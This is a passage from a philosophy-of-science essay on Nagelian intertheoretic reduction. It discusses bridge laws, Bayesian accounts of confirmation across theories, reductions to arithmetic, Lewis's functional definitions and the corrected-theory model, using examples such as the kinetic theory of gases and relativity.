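Therefore, deducing the Boyle-Charles law using Nagel's postulate, 2E/3 = kT, does not by itself show that the postulate is true of temperature as people already measured it.

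## What a successful deduction establishes

Liefke and Hartmann, in *Montague Reduction, Confirmation, and the Syntax-Semantics Relation*, say that Nagelian reduction makes our theories more economical, explains why T_t succeeded, shows that the theories are consistent if T_b is, and lets evidence for either theory support the other. Logic alone guarantees some of these benefits, but the claim about evidence needs further assumptions.

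### Truth

If T_b and a set D of bridge laws together imply every law of T_t, then anyone who accepts T_b and D can keep using T_t for predictions, because deduction preserves truth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a weaker notion of reduction that Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed in 1956. They required only that T_b explain every observation that T_t explains, and more systematically. In this sense the oxygen theory of combustion reduces the phlogiston theory, according to which burning things give off a special substance. But the success of the oxygen theory gives chemists no reason to rely on the phlogiston theory, since nothing links what the two theories claim about the world.

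If experiments refute a law of T_t, at least one premise of its deduction must be false, though the deduction doesn't show which. When real gases turned out not to obey pV = kT exactly, physicists kept Newton's laws and changed the special hypotheses about molecules.

The truth of T_t doesn't guarantee the truth of T_b, but deducing successful laws from T_b can still help it gain acceptance. For example, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism gained support when physicists derived the predictions of optics from it.

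### Consistency

Two well-confirmed theories about the same things may contradict each other without anyone noticing. In *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, Tešić describes removing this worry as one of the main aims of reduction, and holds that a deduction is enough to remove it. But a deduction is enough only if its premises are consistent, since contradictory premises imply everything, including T_t.

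If D contains only explicit definitions of terms that T_b lacks, the qualification is easy to meet. Such definitions can't make a consistent theory inconsistent, so if T_b is consistent, T_t is too, and both theories can be true together. The same holds for relative interpretations. For example, if someone derived 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, set theorists could translate the derivation line by line and obtain a contradiction in ZF.

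The consistency argument works even if the bridge laws are false. Defining "x < y" as "x divides y and x ≠ y" misdescribes the relation "smaller than", but it still shows that the theory of strict order is consistent if the theory of partial order is. Auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that molecules are perfectly elastic, aren't definitions, so physicists have to check separately that they are compatible with the rest of T_b.

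### Fewer terms and fewer laws

Explicit definitions let us eliminate the terms of T_t, so the primitive terms of T_b suffice for both theories. The laws of T_t become theorems. The total number of independent laws falls only if the deduction uses few enough bridge laws, because a bridge law about a term already in use is itself a law.

Deducing pV = kT from the postulate 2E/3 = kT replaces one assumed law with another. It reduces the number of independent assumptions only if the postulate also implies something else. For a mole of a gas made of single atoms, the postulate implies that E = 3/2 × 8.314 × T, so warming the gas by one kelvin at constant volume should take about 12.5 joules. Measured values for helium and argon are close to this. In classical thermodynamics, this heat capacity is an independent fact, since a gas can obey the Boyle-Charles law and have a different heat capacity.

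Having fewer terms also doesn't always mean believing in fewer things. As Tešić points out, a reduction leaves us with fewer things only if its bridge laws state identities. Maxwell's identification of light with electromagnetic waves, for example, left physicists with one class of waves instead of two. A bridge law stating only that two quantities always occur together supports the same deductions but leaves us with both quantities.

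### A floor under the probability of T_t

Since T_t is true whenever T_b and D are both true, it is at least as probable as their conjunction:

P(T_t) ≥ P(T_b and D)

A physicist who gives the conjunction a probability of 0.8 can't consistently give T_t less. But evidence for the conjunction isn't always evidence for T_t, because T_t might be true for some other reason, and the evidence might count against that reason. Tešić offers the contrary principle, that evidence for a hypothesis also supports its consequences, as part of the informal case for thinking that reduction spreads confirmation.

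Here are one person's probabilities before and after some new evidence:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| T_b and D are both true, so T_t is true | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| T_t is true, but T_b and D are not both true | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| T_t is false | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The probability of the conjunction, which is a lower bound on the probability of T_t, rises from 0.3 to 0.5, while the probability of T_t falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Ordinary evidence can have this effect. By Bayes' theorem, the probabilities change in this way if the evidence had a probability of 0.5 given the conjunction, 0.15 given that T_t is true but the conjunction is false, and 0.6 given that T_t is false.

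Boyle's law may be an example. Newton showed that the law would hold if a gas consisted of stationary particles that repelled their neighbours with a force inversely proportional to distance. Someone who thought this was the most likely explanation of the law would give most of their probability to the middle row. Strong experimental evidence against stationary particles could then make the kinetic theory more probable and Boyle's law less probable.

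Support can also fail to pass from T_t to the conjunction of T_b and D. If we reverse the table, the probability of T_t rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while that of the conjunction falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Becoming certain of T_t is an exception. Starting from the original "before" column, we would then divide 0.3 by 0.9, and the probability of the conjunction would rise to one third.

### The Bayesian analysis

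Evidence for one theory therefore doesn't support another just because one theory entails the other. In *Confirmation and Reduction*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) identify conditions under which it does. In their Bayesian framework, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. They represent the theories and the evidence as a network, in which an arrow from one proposition to another means that the probability of the second depends directly on whether the first is true.

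The network includes three kinds of evidence. E_b bears directly only on T_b, E_t only on T_t, and E on both. *Coherence and Reduction* (2021) gives examples in which T_b is statistical mechanics and T_t is thermodynamics. The way a metal's electrical conductivity varies with temperature supports only statistical mechanics, while the Joule–Thomson process (a change in a gas's temperature as it expands through a valve) supports only thermodynamics. Evidence for the second law supports both.

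Before the reduction, no arrows connect T_b and T_t, and the analysis treats them as independent. Learning E_b then makes no difference to T_t. Afterwards, a chain of arrows connects them:

T_b → T_b* → T_t* → T_t

The analysis uses the generalized Nagel-Schaffner model, which allows T_t to be corrected. T_b* is a special version of T_b that includes auxiliary assumptions, such as pV = 2E/3 for an ideal gas. T_t*, the corrected theory, closely resembles T_t and follows from T_b* and the bridge laws. For the Boyle-Charles law, T_t* is identical to T_t.

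E_b now confirms T_t if three conditions hold:

1. E_b is more probable if T_b is true than if it is false.
2. T_b* is more probable if T_b is true than if it is false.
3. T_t is more probable if T_t* is true than if it is false.

E_t confirms T_b under the same conditions, except that the first condition concerns E_t and T_t instead of E_b and T_b. The table above gives a different result because evidence there can bear directly on rival explanations of T_t. In the network, E_b can change the probability of T_t only by changing the probability of T_b.

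Tešić accepts these results but objects to how the original network treats the bridge law. The network gives T_t* a probability of 1 if T_b* is true and 0 if it is false, with the bridge law left as a background assumption. But pV = 2E/3 does not imply pV = kT without the postulate about temperature. These probabilities also make T_b* and T_t* imply each other, and therefore equally probable, although reduction is supposed to run in one direction. The original analysis allowed the arrow between T_b* and T_t* to be reversed, but Tešić shows that neither E_b nor E_t would then support the other theory.

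His solution is to add the bridge law to the network as a proposition B with its own probability, b. T_t* is certain if T_b* and B are both true, and otherwise has some probability a between 0 and 1. The conditions for confirmation stay the same, but we can now calculate how much support gets through. His proof implies that when we learn E_b, the increase in the probability of T_t is the product of four numbers:

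- the increase in the probability of T_b
- P(T_b* if T_b) − P(T_b* if not T_b)
- b(1 − a)
- P(T_t if T_t*) − P(T_t if not T_t*)

Suppose that E_b raises the probability of T_b from 0.5 to 0.8, the two differences are 0.6 and 0.7, and a is 0.1. If b is 0.7, the probability of T_t rises by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.63 × 0.7, or about 0.08. If b is 0.9, it rises by about 0.10. So the more confident scientists are in the bridge law, the more evidence for one theory supports the other. Tešić also proves that E_b supports T_t even when scientists already have E_t, which matters because most reduced theories had plenty of evidence of their own.

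One of the corrections doesn't fit his own example. Given 2E/3 = kT, the equations pV = 2E/3 and pV = kT imply each other, so if B is true and T_b* is false, T_t* should have probability 0 instead of a. The reduction is still one-way, because the Boyle-Charles law doesn't imply Newton's laws. Changing that value to 0 replaces b(1 − a) with b in the calculation, but the conditions for confirmation stay the same.

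The assumption that the theories start out independent matters more. Many physicists suspected a connection between heat and molecular motion long before anyone derived one theory from the other, so the assumption suits only those scientists who saw no connection until the derivation. The conditions also assume that nobody has yet observed the shared evidence, E. Once E has been observed, support for T_b can count against T_t if the two are competing explanations of E, just as learning that it rained makes it less likely that someone used a sprinkler on a wet lawn. This effect may offset the support that passes along the chain.

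*Coherence and Reduction* uses three measures of coherence to compare how well the two theories fit together before and after the reduction. One measure divides the probability that both theories are true by the probability that at least one is. Coherence increases on all three measures when the second and third conditions hold, although two of the comparisons require T_t to have the same prior probability before and after the reduction. This result adds less than it might seem to, because all three measures respond to the same new dependence between T_b and T_t.

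### How often physicists can make such deductions

Butterfield argues that deductions of this kind are common in physics, provided we specify the theories narrowly enough. "Classical thermodynamics" and "wave optics" can refer to bodies of work so large and open-ended that nobody could state them fully, let alone deduce one from another. But he finds many examples among more specific theories, some of which are still quite general. For example, the statistical mechanics of isolated classical systems in equilibrium can be deduced from the mechanics of their particles, provided that it adds only the microcanonical measure, which we can define using calculus.

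In *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), Butterfield asks only that the deductions be valid by the ordinary standards of mathematics and physics, so they don't have to be in a formal language.

He credits much of this success to two general facts about how physics describes composite systems. One is that, within each theory, the same rule for combining systems applies to every collection of them. In classical mechanics, three numbers for position and three for momentum give the state of a particle, so 6N numbers give the state of N particles. Quantum theory uses a different rule, the tensor product, which multiplies the numbers of basic states. Two systems with two basic states each have four together, and ten such systems have 1,024.

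The other fact is that no fundamental force acts only when there are enough particles, or only when they are arranged in a certain way. As Butterfield puts it, classical and quantum physics postulate only forces between two bodies. Ten particles form 45 pairs, and once we know the force within each pair, we can add these forces to find the total force on each particle. Nuclear physicists use forces among three protons or neutrons at a time, but they attribute these to the particles' internal structure, which their models leave out.

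Because of these two facts, a theory of a few particles contains the basic equations for a great many. Physicists don't need a new postulate for each larger system, though they still have to find the definitions and carry out the deduction. Both facts could have been false. In the 1920s the philosopher C. D. Broad conjectured that chemistry would need forces that depend on configuration, which Butterfield considers a reasonable guess at the time. Butterfield thinks it is extraordinary good luck that physics is so uniform.

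### The case for disunity

Some physicists have looked for places where this uniformity breaks down. Ilya Prigogine sought new laws that distinguish past from future, to explain irreversible processes such as the flow of heat. Anthony Leggett began his work on superfluid helium expecting that ordinary quantum mechanics could not explain its behaviour and that physicists would have to add new forces. Butterfield takes both programmes seriously, and agrees that showing that a reduction fails can be as important scientifically as achieving one. But ordinary quantum mechanics did explain the helium's behaviour, and most physicists doubt that Prigogine's laws are needed. Butterfield sees the fact that such programmes are unorthodox as a sign of how much unity physicists have already found.

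This reply concerns the search for new fundamental laws, but other critics think that accepted physics is already disunified. Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber argued in 1993 that modern quantum field theory supports pluralism about what exists and counts against reductionism as a method. They appealed to effective field theories, which physicists use only within a limited range of energies. Butterfield draws the opposite conclusion from much the same physics. Our best theories of particles are renormalizable, which roughly means that physicists can remove the infinities from their predictions by measuring a finite number of quantities, such as masses and charges. Interactions that lack this feature may occur at very high energies, but their effects shrink rapidly as the energy falls. Many different high-energy theories therefore imply that a renormalizable theory will be accurate at the energies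 physicists can reach. Butterfield counts these results as a family of Nagelian reductions.

If he is right, a theory's limited range is no obstacle to reducing it, since T_b can explain why the theory works within that range. But his narrow way of specifying theories limits what the examples show. Deducing one part of thermodynamics doesn't reduce the rest, and pluralists can reply that the disunity lies in what the deductions leave out. He also admits that nobody has yet given a rigorous mathematical definition of the relevant interacting quantum field theories in four-dimensional spacetime. Until someone does, these deductions can't guarantee consistency as a definitional extension does.

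## Whether deduction from definitions is enough

Let T_t be a theory whose only axiom is that some things are mental and some are not. Let T_b be a theory of weight, which implies that some things are heavier than one kilogram and some are not. If we define "mental" as "heavier than one kilogram", T_t follows from T_b. The definition is false as a bridge law, because it makes a brick mental and a mouse not, but the deduction is still valid and its conclusion is true.

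Butterfield and Isham agree with many other philosophers that definitional extension is sometimes too weak to count as reduction. Making T_t richer does not solve this problem if T_b includes arithmetic and we may define the terms of T_t however we like. The T_t in this example contains so few claims that almost any definition would work. A serious theory of the mind contains hundreds of connected claims about belief, desire, memory and pain, and facts about weight alone are unlikely to match them all.

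### Reducing everything to arithmetic

The general result is the arithmetized completeness theorem, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays proved in an early form in 1939 and Solomon Feferman generalized in 1960. It covers every consistent theory T in first-order logic (where "all" and "some" range over objects but not over properties) whose axioms a computer could list. Let Con(T) be the statement that no contradiction follows from those axioms. According to the theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) together with Con(T) interprets T. This means that a relative interpretation, like the one that turns arithmetic into set theory, turns every theorem of T into a theorem of PA + Con(T).

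Con(T) is a statement about numbers. Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so we can give each one a number. The claim that no proof from T's axioms ends in a contradiction then becomes the claim that no number has a certain arithmetical property.

The translation comes from a standard proof that every consistent theory has a model:

1. Add infinitely many new names to the language of T, and for each formula φ add an axiom: if anything satisfies φ, then the thing with a certain new name does.
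2. Go through all the sentences of the enlarged language in order. Accept each sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and with everything accepted so far. Otherwise accept its negation.
3. Let the objects be the numbers of the names. Where the accepted sentences identify several names, keep only the smallest number.
4. Translate "n is P" as "the accepted sentences include the one that applies P to name number n".

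No computer could carry out the second step in general, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a formula of arithmetic can still describe the outcome, and that is enough for a definition. Given Con(T), arithmetic implies that the accepted sentences never contradict one another, and the translation of each axiom of T follows.

Suppose someone writes out the phlogiston theory of combustion in first-order logic. If the theory is consistent, it reduces in this sense to arithmetic plus the statement of its consistency, with numbers serving as flames and as phlogiston. Given two consistent theories of gases that contradict each other, one with the law pV = kT and the other with pV² = kT, each reduces in the same way. We learn nothing about fire or gases from these reductions, because they establish only the consistency we had already assumed.

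The theorem also raises a problem for the proposal to include set theory and calculus in the logic underlying T_b. Set theory implies Con(T) for many simple theories, so it can interpret them without using any of T_b's physical laws. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, call such constructions "mock-ups" and admit that they are easy to construct. For example, we can build a mock-up of facts about cats from prime numbers. They reply that exhibiting even one reduction is a substantial achievement, as it was for Bourbaki. But the theorem supplies one mechanically for every theory it covers, so the achievement must be finding a reduction that meets some further condition. They list several candidates: the definitions could be required to give synonyms, the construction to use things from T_t's own subject matter, or the deduction to be short or natural.

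### Quine's proxy functions

W. V. Quine faced a similar problem in *Ontological Reduction and the World of Numbers* (1964). Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem had proved that any first-order theory with a model has one whose objects are all whole numbers. This seemed to imply that we could reduce everything to numbers and believe in nothing else. Quine wanted to rule this out while keeping the reductions that mathematicians accept.

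His solution was to require a proxy function, which assigns to each object of T_t an object of T_b that stands in for it. For each predicate P of T_t, there must also be a formula of T_b that is true of the stand-ins exactly when P is true of the original objects. One of his examples comes from Carnap. "The temperature of the room is 20 °C" seems to refer to a peculiar object, 20 °C. We can do without such objects if we let the number n stand in for n °C and replace "the temperature of the room is" with "the temperature of the room in degrees Celsius is".

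In effect, Quine asks for true bridge laws, in a form that also works when the two theories are about different objects. The phlogiston theory fails this test because there is no phlogiston to assign a proxy to. The theory of the real numbers and their order doesn't reduce to a theory of whole numbers either. Suppose that a < b and both have the proxy n. The formula that translates "<" must then hold between n and itself, because a < b, and also fail to hold, because a is not less than itself. So different real numbers need different proxies, but Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

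But the requirement still allows some unwelcome cases. If every object stands in for itself, defining "mental" as "heavy" fails, since bricks are heavy but not mental. If we instead assign a different brick to each mental thing and a different feather to each other thing, the definition succeeds (given enough bricks and feathers). The requirement also still allows reductions to arithmetic. Suppose we number the ten patients in a ward, and patients 3, 4 and 8 have a fever. If we translate "has a fever" as "is 3, 4 or 8", every truth about which patients have a fever becomes a truth of arithmetic, but arithmetic doesn't explain why those patients have a fever.

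### Relativity inside classical physics

These constructions replace the objects of T_t with something else. But in *Comparing Classical and Relativistic Kinematics in First-Order Logic*, Lefever and Székely (2017) found a deduction in which bodies remain bodies and light signals remain light signals. They interpret special relativity in classical kinematics, the theory of motion that relativity replaced. This is surprising because physicists normally expect the newer theory to account for the success of the older one.

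Their classical theory has absolute time and an ether, a frame of reference in which light travels at the same speed in every direction. Its inertial observers, who move in straight lines at constant speed, can have any finite speed. In special relativity, light has the same speed for every inertial observer, and no inertial observer can reach that speed. To avoid a contradiction, the translation changes what it means for an observer to assign a time and place to an event. It treats relativistic observers as classical observers who move through the ether more slowly than light. These observers locate events by radar. They send out a light signal, note when its reflection returns, and assume both legs of the trip took equally long. The translation then multiplies the results by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the observer's speed through the ether and c is the speed of light.

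Suppose a ship leaves the origin at 0.6 times the speed of light and immediately sends a light signal ahead. After two years, the signal reflects off a mirror two light-years from the origin, and it meets the ship half a year later. In classical terms, the ship has travelled 1.2 light-years when the signal reaches the mirror, so the signal has gained only 0.8 light-years on it in two years. The radar method places the reflection halfway through the 2.5 years, at a time of 1.25 years and a distance of 1.25 light-years. Multiplying both by √(1 − 0.36), which is 0.8, gives one year and one light-year, the values that special relativity assigns to the reflection in the ship's frame.

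Lefever and Székely also prove that no such interpretation exists in the other direction. Special relativity has models in which a symmetry can take any inertial observer to any other. Definitions must be invariant under such symmetries, so they can't sort observers by their speed through an ether. But if we add a predicate to relativity that picks out one frame as the ether, and remove from the classical theory all observers who move at or above the speed of light, the two theories become definitionally equivalent.

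We don't even need to remove the fast observers. If the speed of light is 1, we can translate a speed V as V/(1 + V), so that 1 becomes 1/2, 3 becomes 3/4, and no speed reaches 1. Classical kinematics is therefore definitionally equivalent to special relativity with an ether. Lefever and Székely remark that a speed limit seems to be an important physical difference, and that this translation has no physical motivation. Butterfield and Gomes cite a similar result by Laurenz Hudetz about four-dimensional Euclidean geometry and Minkowski geometry (the geometry of relativistic spacetime). Each can be a definitional extension of the other, because we can recover the real numbers from either and use them to construct the other.

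Whether special relativity really reduces to classical kinematics depends on whether the definitions are true of measured time and distance. When the reflection returns, a good clock on the ship would show 2.5 years according to classical physics but 2 years according to special relativity. Experiments with moving clocks support relativity. A classical physicist could make the definitions true by adding the hypothesis that motion through the ether slows clocks and shortens rods, as in later versions of Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory. But that physical hypothesis is not part of classical kinematics.

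### Further conditions

Butterfield reads Nagel as requiring that the formula defining each term of T_t play a role in T_b. Butterfield and Gomes take this to mean that the formula should be reasonably short and conceptually unified. This rules out "is 3, 4 or 8" as a definition of having a fever, and probably also the formula about accepted sentences. But "heavier than one kilogram" is short and unified, so we still need to require that bridge laws be true. The condition also doesn't leave us with just one definition because, as Butterfield and Gomes point out, we can often use set theory to turn a short definition into an equally short rival.

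Conditions on definitions are not enough either, because most deductions in science also use auxiliary assumptions. Without limits on these, we could assume "if T_b is true, then T_t is true" and deduce any theory from any other. In *Genetics and Reductionism* (1998), Sahotra Sarkar asks that a reductive explanation rely only on rules from the more fundamental domain. This rules out such assumptions, but it may exclude too much. The statistical assumption of the kinetic theory, for instance, is not a law of mechanics, so on a strict reading the Boyle-Charles law would reduce at most to mechanics combined with a theory of probability. Nagel's demand for independent evidence is more lenient, since an assumption from any domain could meet it.

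Many philosophers also require that T_b explain T_t. Hempel and Nagel thought that deducing something from well-supported laws was a way of explaining it. But given the position of the sun, we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from its height, or the height from the shadow. The shadow doesn't explain the height. Definitional equivalence creates the same problem for whole theories. Given suitable definitions, classical kinematics and relativity with an ether imply each other, but at most one can explain the other. Anyone who requires explanation must therefore say what it involves besides deduction, and philosophers disagree about that. Butterfield and Isham add that T_t may have explanations or ways of modelling things that have no counterpart in T_b, even when every term of T_t has a definition.

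Robert Causey proposed in 1972 that a bridge law must state that the attributes its predicates express are identical, not just that the predicates are co-extensive. It is doubtful that even Nagel's postulate about temperature meets this standard. Butterfield and Isham note that in more advanced statistical mechanics, temperature is a parameter of a probability distribution and appears in many laws and explanations. One could conclude that temperature and mean kinetic energy are different properties that happen to coincide in gases.

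Identities leave less to explain than correlations do. If pain merely accompanies a certain brain process, we can ask why it does, and why we don't feel an itch instead. We don't have to explain this connection if pain is the process itself. Jaegwon Kim, whom Butterfield quotes, complains that Nagel's bridge laws are "brute unexplained primitives" and that Nagelian reduction is "philosophically empty". Someone who believes that minds are not physical could accept all these laws as correlations, and then accept that psychology follows from neuroscience.

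However, any experiment that supports an identity would also support the corresponding correlation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. J. C. Smart appealed to Ockham's razor in 1959 to argue for reductionism about the mind. On this view, we should identify sensations with brain processes because believing in one thing is simpler than believing in two. A dualist can reply that the simpler view may be false.

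### How to deduce a bridge law

David Lewis found a way to establish identities without relying on simplicity. He stated it in general form in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), and Butterfield and Gomes defend it as an improvement on Nagel. For pain, the argument runs as follows:

1. Pain is the one state that occupies a certain role: tissue damage typically causes it, and it typically causes distress and attempts to avoid whatever did the damage.
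2. The firing of C-fibres is the one state that occupies this role.
3. Therefore, pain is the firing of C-fibres.

"The firing of C-fibres" is a placeholder for whatever neuroscientists discover. The first premise comes from everyday psychology and the second from neuroscience. The conclusion is a bridge law that follows from the premises. This answers Kim's complaint, because the bridge law is no longer a primitive assumption.

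The first premise is a functional definition, and such definitions seem to be circular. People who believe that it is raining take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and people who want to stay dry take one only if they believe that it is raining, so we seem to need each state to define the other. Lewis's solution is to define all the mental terms at once. We write the whole theory as one sentence, replace each mental term with a variable, and define the mental states as the only states that together make the result true. Simultaneous equations work in a similar way. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 both contain both unknowns, but their only solution is x = 7 and y = 3. The first equation alone has many solutions, and Lewis's method fails in the same way if more than one set of states fits the theory.

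Lewis's method blocks the reduction of the mental to weight. In that example, T_t gives "mental" only the role of a property that some things have and others lack. Countless properties occupy this role, so the second premise is false and no bridge law follows. The method also blocks the translation into arithmetic. Terms such as "umbrella" and "tissue damage" belong neither to the mental vocabulary nor to that of neuroscience, and they keep their ordinary meanings throughout, so numbers don't occupy a role that includes causing someone to pick up an umbrella.

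The second premise, that certain brain states occupy the roles of pain, belief and desire, amounts to the laws of everyday psychology with neural terms in place of mental ones. These are the same translated laws that T_b has to imply in any definitional extension. Lewis's argument adds a reason to choose these definitions over others that would also yield the laws.

The argument also applies to temperature. Bodies in contact come to have the same temperature, but they also come to have the same squared temperature, so we need more than this fact to single out one quantity. Suppose we add that temperature is the quantity T for which pV = kT in an ideal gas. Mechanics and the statistical assumption imply that pV = 2E/3, so 2E/3k is the quantity that occupies this role, and Nagel's postulate follows. The size of a degree is still conventional, but Butterfield and Gomes welcome this freedom,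 since no theory should determine our units. However, the Boyle-Charles law is now part of how we specify temperature, so deducing it afterwards is less impressive. We learn from the kinetic theory that some quantity occupies the role, and which quantity it is.

Both premises of the argument about pain are open to challenge. Some philosophers deny that any role could capture how pain feels, which would make the first premise false. Butterfield and Gomes disagree but give no argument. The second premise requires that only one state occupy the role, which is plausible at most within one kind of creature. Artificial properties constructed using set theory might also occupy the role. Lewis excludes these by giving priority to natural properties, which mark objective similarities between things. Butterfield and Gomes think less ambitious replies may be enough for the physical properties that interest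 them, such as simultaneity, because these have so many connections to other properties and to observation.

Kim's account of reduction also uses functional definitions, but he presents it as an alternative to Nagel's. Butterfield and Gomes still consider it Nagelian, because the laws of T_t follow from T_b and the bridge laws. On this point, Kim and his critics disagree more about what to call the method than about how it works.

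### How far the conditions are a matter of words

Butterfield suspects that much of the debate about whether reduction requires more than deduction is partly verbal. If we add extra conditions, such as identities or explanations, we exclude some deductions in which T_t has properties or explanations of its own. He thinks this choice matters less than the fact that someone has made the deduction. Butterfield and Isham doubt that there is a single best concept of reduction. They also use this point to answer claims that physics is disunified. On their reading, such claims imply that few deductions meet the extra conditions, but there could still be a great many deductions.

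Butterfield considers the objection that philosophers should assess how well our theories fit together, and whether science is a "rising edifice" or a "shambolic patchwork". According to this objection, deductions alone don't settle the matter, because it also depends on what explains what and which properties are identical. Butterfield agrees, adding only that the choice of a word doesn't settle it either.

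The translation into arithmetic raises a stronger objection. If reduction requires only that T_t follow from T_b and some set of definitions, then a huge range of unrelated theories reduces to any T_b that includes enough mathematics, and we learn almost nothing from a claim of reduction. Butterfield says that the definitions must be "judiciously chosen", but he means chosen to yield the theorems of T_t, and the arithmetical definitions do yield them.

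At least one extra condition, that the bridge laws be true, is therefore more than a verbal matter. Even if a false bridge law has yielded only true laws so far, we have no reason to trust the next prediction we make with it. Whether a true bridge law also states an identity makes no difference to what we can predict, so physicists can leave that question open. But philosophers need to answer it if they want to know whether pain is anything more than a process in the brain.

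## Theories that are corrected rather than deduced

Even with true bridge laws, many of the standard examples of reduction are not strict deductions. According to Galileo's law of falling bodies, a body that falls freely near the earth's surface has constant acceleration. According to Newton's theory of gravitation, the acceleration depends on the distance to the earth's centre, so it increases as the body falls. If g is the acceleration at ground level and R is the earth's radius, Newton's theory implies that the acceleration at height h is

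g/(1 + h/R)²

as long as we treat the earth as a sphere and ignore its air and rotation. When h is much smaller than R, this is close to g(1 − 2h/R). Since R is about 6,371 kilometres, the acceleration grows by about 3 parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres. The fall takes four and a half seconds, and the body lands roughly 60 millionths of a second later than it would if its acceleration had been g all the way down. Galileo could not have detected this difference. But the difference is never zero, so the two theories contradict each other, and a consistent theory can't imply something that contradicts it.

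The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made this objection in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962). If we describe the earth correctly, he argued, we can deduce only a law that nearly agrees with Galileo's. To deduce Galileo's law itself, we would have to describe the earth falsely. For example, Newton's theory implies that gravity would be the same at every height above an infinite flat slab of rock, so Galileo's law would be exactly true there. But that deduction doesn't explain why the law works so well on a round earth.

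Feyerabend thought we should expect such conflicts. Two theories can disagree and still fit the same measurements, because every measurement has a margin of error and every general theory covers cases that nobody has observed. Later theories also tend to come with better instruments, so scientists who required a new theory to agree exactly with its predecessor would have to ignore their best data. He called long-lasting agreement among theories "an alarming sign that no new ideas are being produced". He did accept that Nagel's account works fairly well for simple generalizations such as "all ravens are black".

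Feyerabend rejected the reply that everybody knows reductions are only approximate. He argued that deducibility was the core of Nagel's account, so giving it up means giving up the account. He also thought approximation was too vague and subjective to replace deducibility.

### Agreement about observations

Kemeny and Oppenheim's weaker notion of reduction doesn't require a deduction of T_t. It asks only that T_b explain the observations that T_t explains and be more systematic, which roughly means predicting more from less data. Newton's theory meets both conditions for Galileo's experiments, because the theories disagree by less than the margin of error. (Kemeny and Oppenheim also required T_t to have some terms that T_b lacks. This would exclude Galileo's law, but we could drop the condition without affecting the others.)

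The trouble, as with the phlogiston and oxygen theories, is that the claims of T_t and T_b need not be connected. Suppose an engineer wants to use Galileo's law to calculate how long a stone will take to fall from a new tower. Both theories explain the falls people have already timed, but that doesn't show that they will predict the same time for this one. The engineer could use Newton's theory instead, but then the reduction gives her no reason to keep using Galileo's law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a reduction can still help T_b gain acceptance.

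### The corrected theory

In 1970 Nagel explicitly allowed approximations and argued that they could be among the auxiliary assumptions of a deduction. This needs some care, because if we take Newton's theory and a correct description of the earth and add the assumption that acceleration is constant, the premises contradict one another, so they imply both Galileo's law and its denial.

Kenneth Schaffner had proposed a way around this problem in 1967. On his model, we deduce a corrected theory, T_t*, from T_b and the bridge laws. T_t* must make more accurate predictions than T_t in almost all cases, show where T_t went wrong and why it worked as well as it did, and have a "strong analogy" with T_t. For falling bodies, T_t* is the law that acceleration at height h is g/(1 + h/R)². Galileo's law goes wrong by leaving out h, but it works well because h/R is tiny for any tower or cliff.

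Schaffner's own main example was optics. Augustin-Jean Fresnel had found laws for how much polarized light a surface reflects and how much it lets through. Arnold Sommerfeld derived a modified version of these laws from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, in which the amounts also depend on how the materials on either side of the surface respond to magnetic fields. Glass, water and air hardly respond, so Fresnel's laws are very nearly right for them.

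Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues defend the generalized Nagel-Schaffner model, the one behind their Bayesian analysis, which gives auxiliary assumptions a larger role than Schaffner did. We can follow its three steps for a mole of gas:

1. Add auxiliary assumptions to T_b and deduce a special version of it, T_b*. Here T_b is the kinetic theory, and we assume that molecules take up space and attract one another. With van der Waals' simplifications, this gives (p + a/V²)(V − b) = 2E/3, where a depends on the strength of the attraction and b on the size of the molecules.
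2. Use bridge laws to put the result in the vocabulary of T_t. Nagel's postulate, 2E/3 = kT, turns the equation into (p + a/V²)(V − b) = kT, which is van der Waals' law. This is T_t*.
3. Show that T_t* is strongly analogous to T_t. Here T_t is the Boyle-Charles law, pV = kT. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, it gives a pressure about 11 per cent higher than van der Waals' law if the gas is in a one-litre vessel, but only 0.4 per cent higher in a 25-litre one.

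The first two steps are deductions, but the third is a comparison. T_t* doesn't have to be exactly true either, since van der Waals' law only approximates the behavior of real gases.

### The low-speed limit of relativity

Nickles, who contrasted the physicists' limits with Nagel's derivations, thought that no single model fits every reduction. He associated Nagel's kind of reduction with pairs of theories that describe the same things at different levels, such as thermodynamics and statistical mechanics. Limits are more useful when T_b is the successor of T_t. They then help explain why the older theory succeeded, and physicists still looking for a successor can use the limit as a guide, because they know which equations the new theory must yield in that limit.

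The usual example is special relativity. A body with rest mass m and speed v has momentum γmv, where c is the speed of light and

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1 + (1/2)(v/c)² + (3/8)(v/c)⁴ + (5/16)(v/c)⁶ + …

In Newtonian mechanics momentum is mv, which we get if we keep only the first term of the series. The earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. The second term is then 0.000000005, so the Newtonian value is too low by 5 parts in a billion. At 0.6 times the speed of light, γ is 1.25 and the Newtonian value is too low by a fifth.

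Physicists describe this by calling Newtonian mechanics the limit of relativity as v/c goes to zero. But Rosaler points out in *Local Reduction in Physics* that if c stays fixed, taking the limit literally gives a theory in which nothing moves. We could let c grow instead, but then we must explain what it means to vary a constant of nature. Nickles required that any such limit make physical sense, but did not specify when it does.

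In practice, physicists keep as many terms of the series as they need. For example, the total energy of a body is γmc², which expands to mc² + mv²/2 + (3/8)mv⁴/c² + …. The second term is the Newtonian kinetic energy. Taking the limit literally would remove it and every later term, but physicists keep it and neglect only the later ones, which are much smaller at low speeds.

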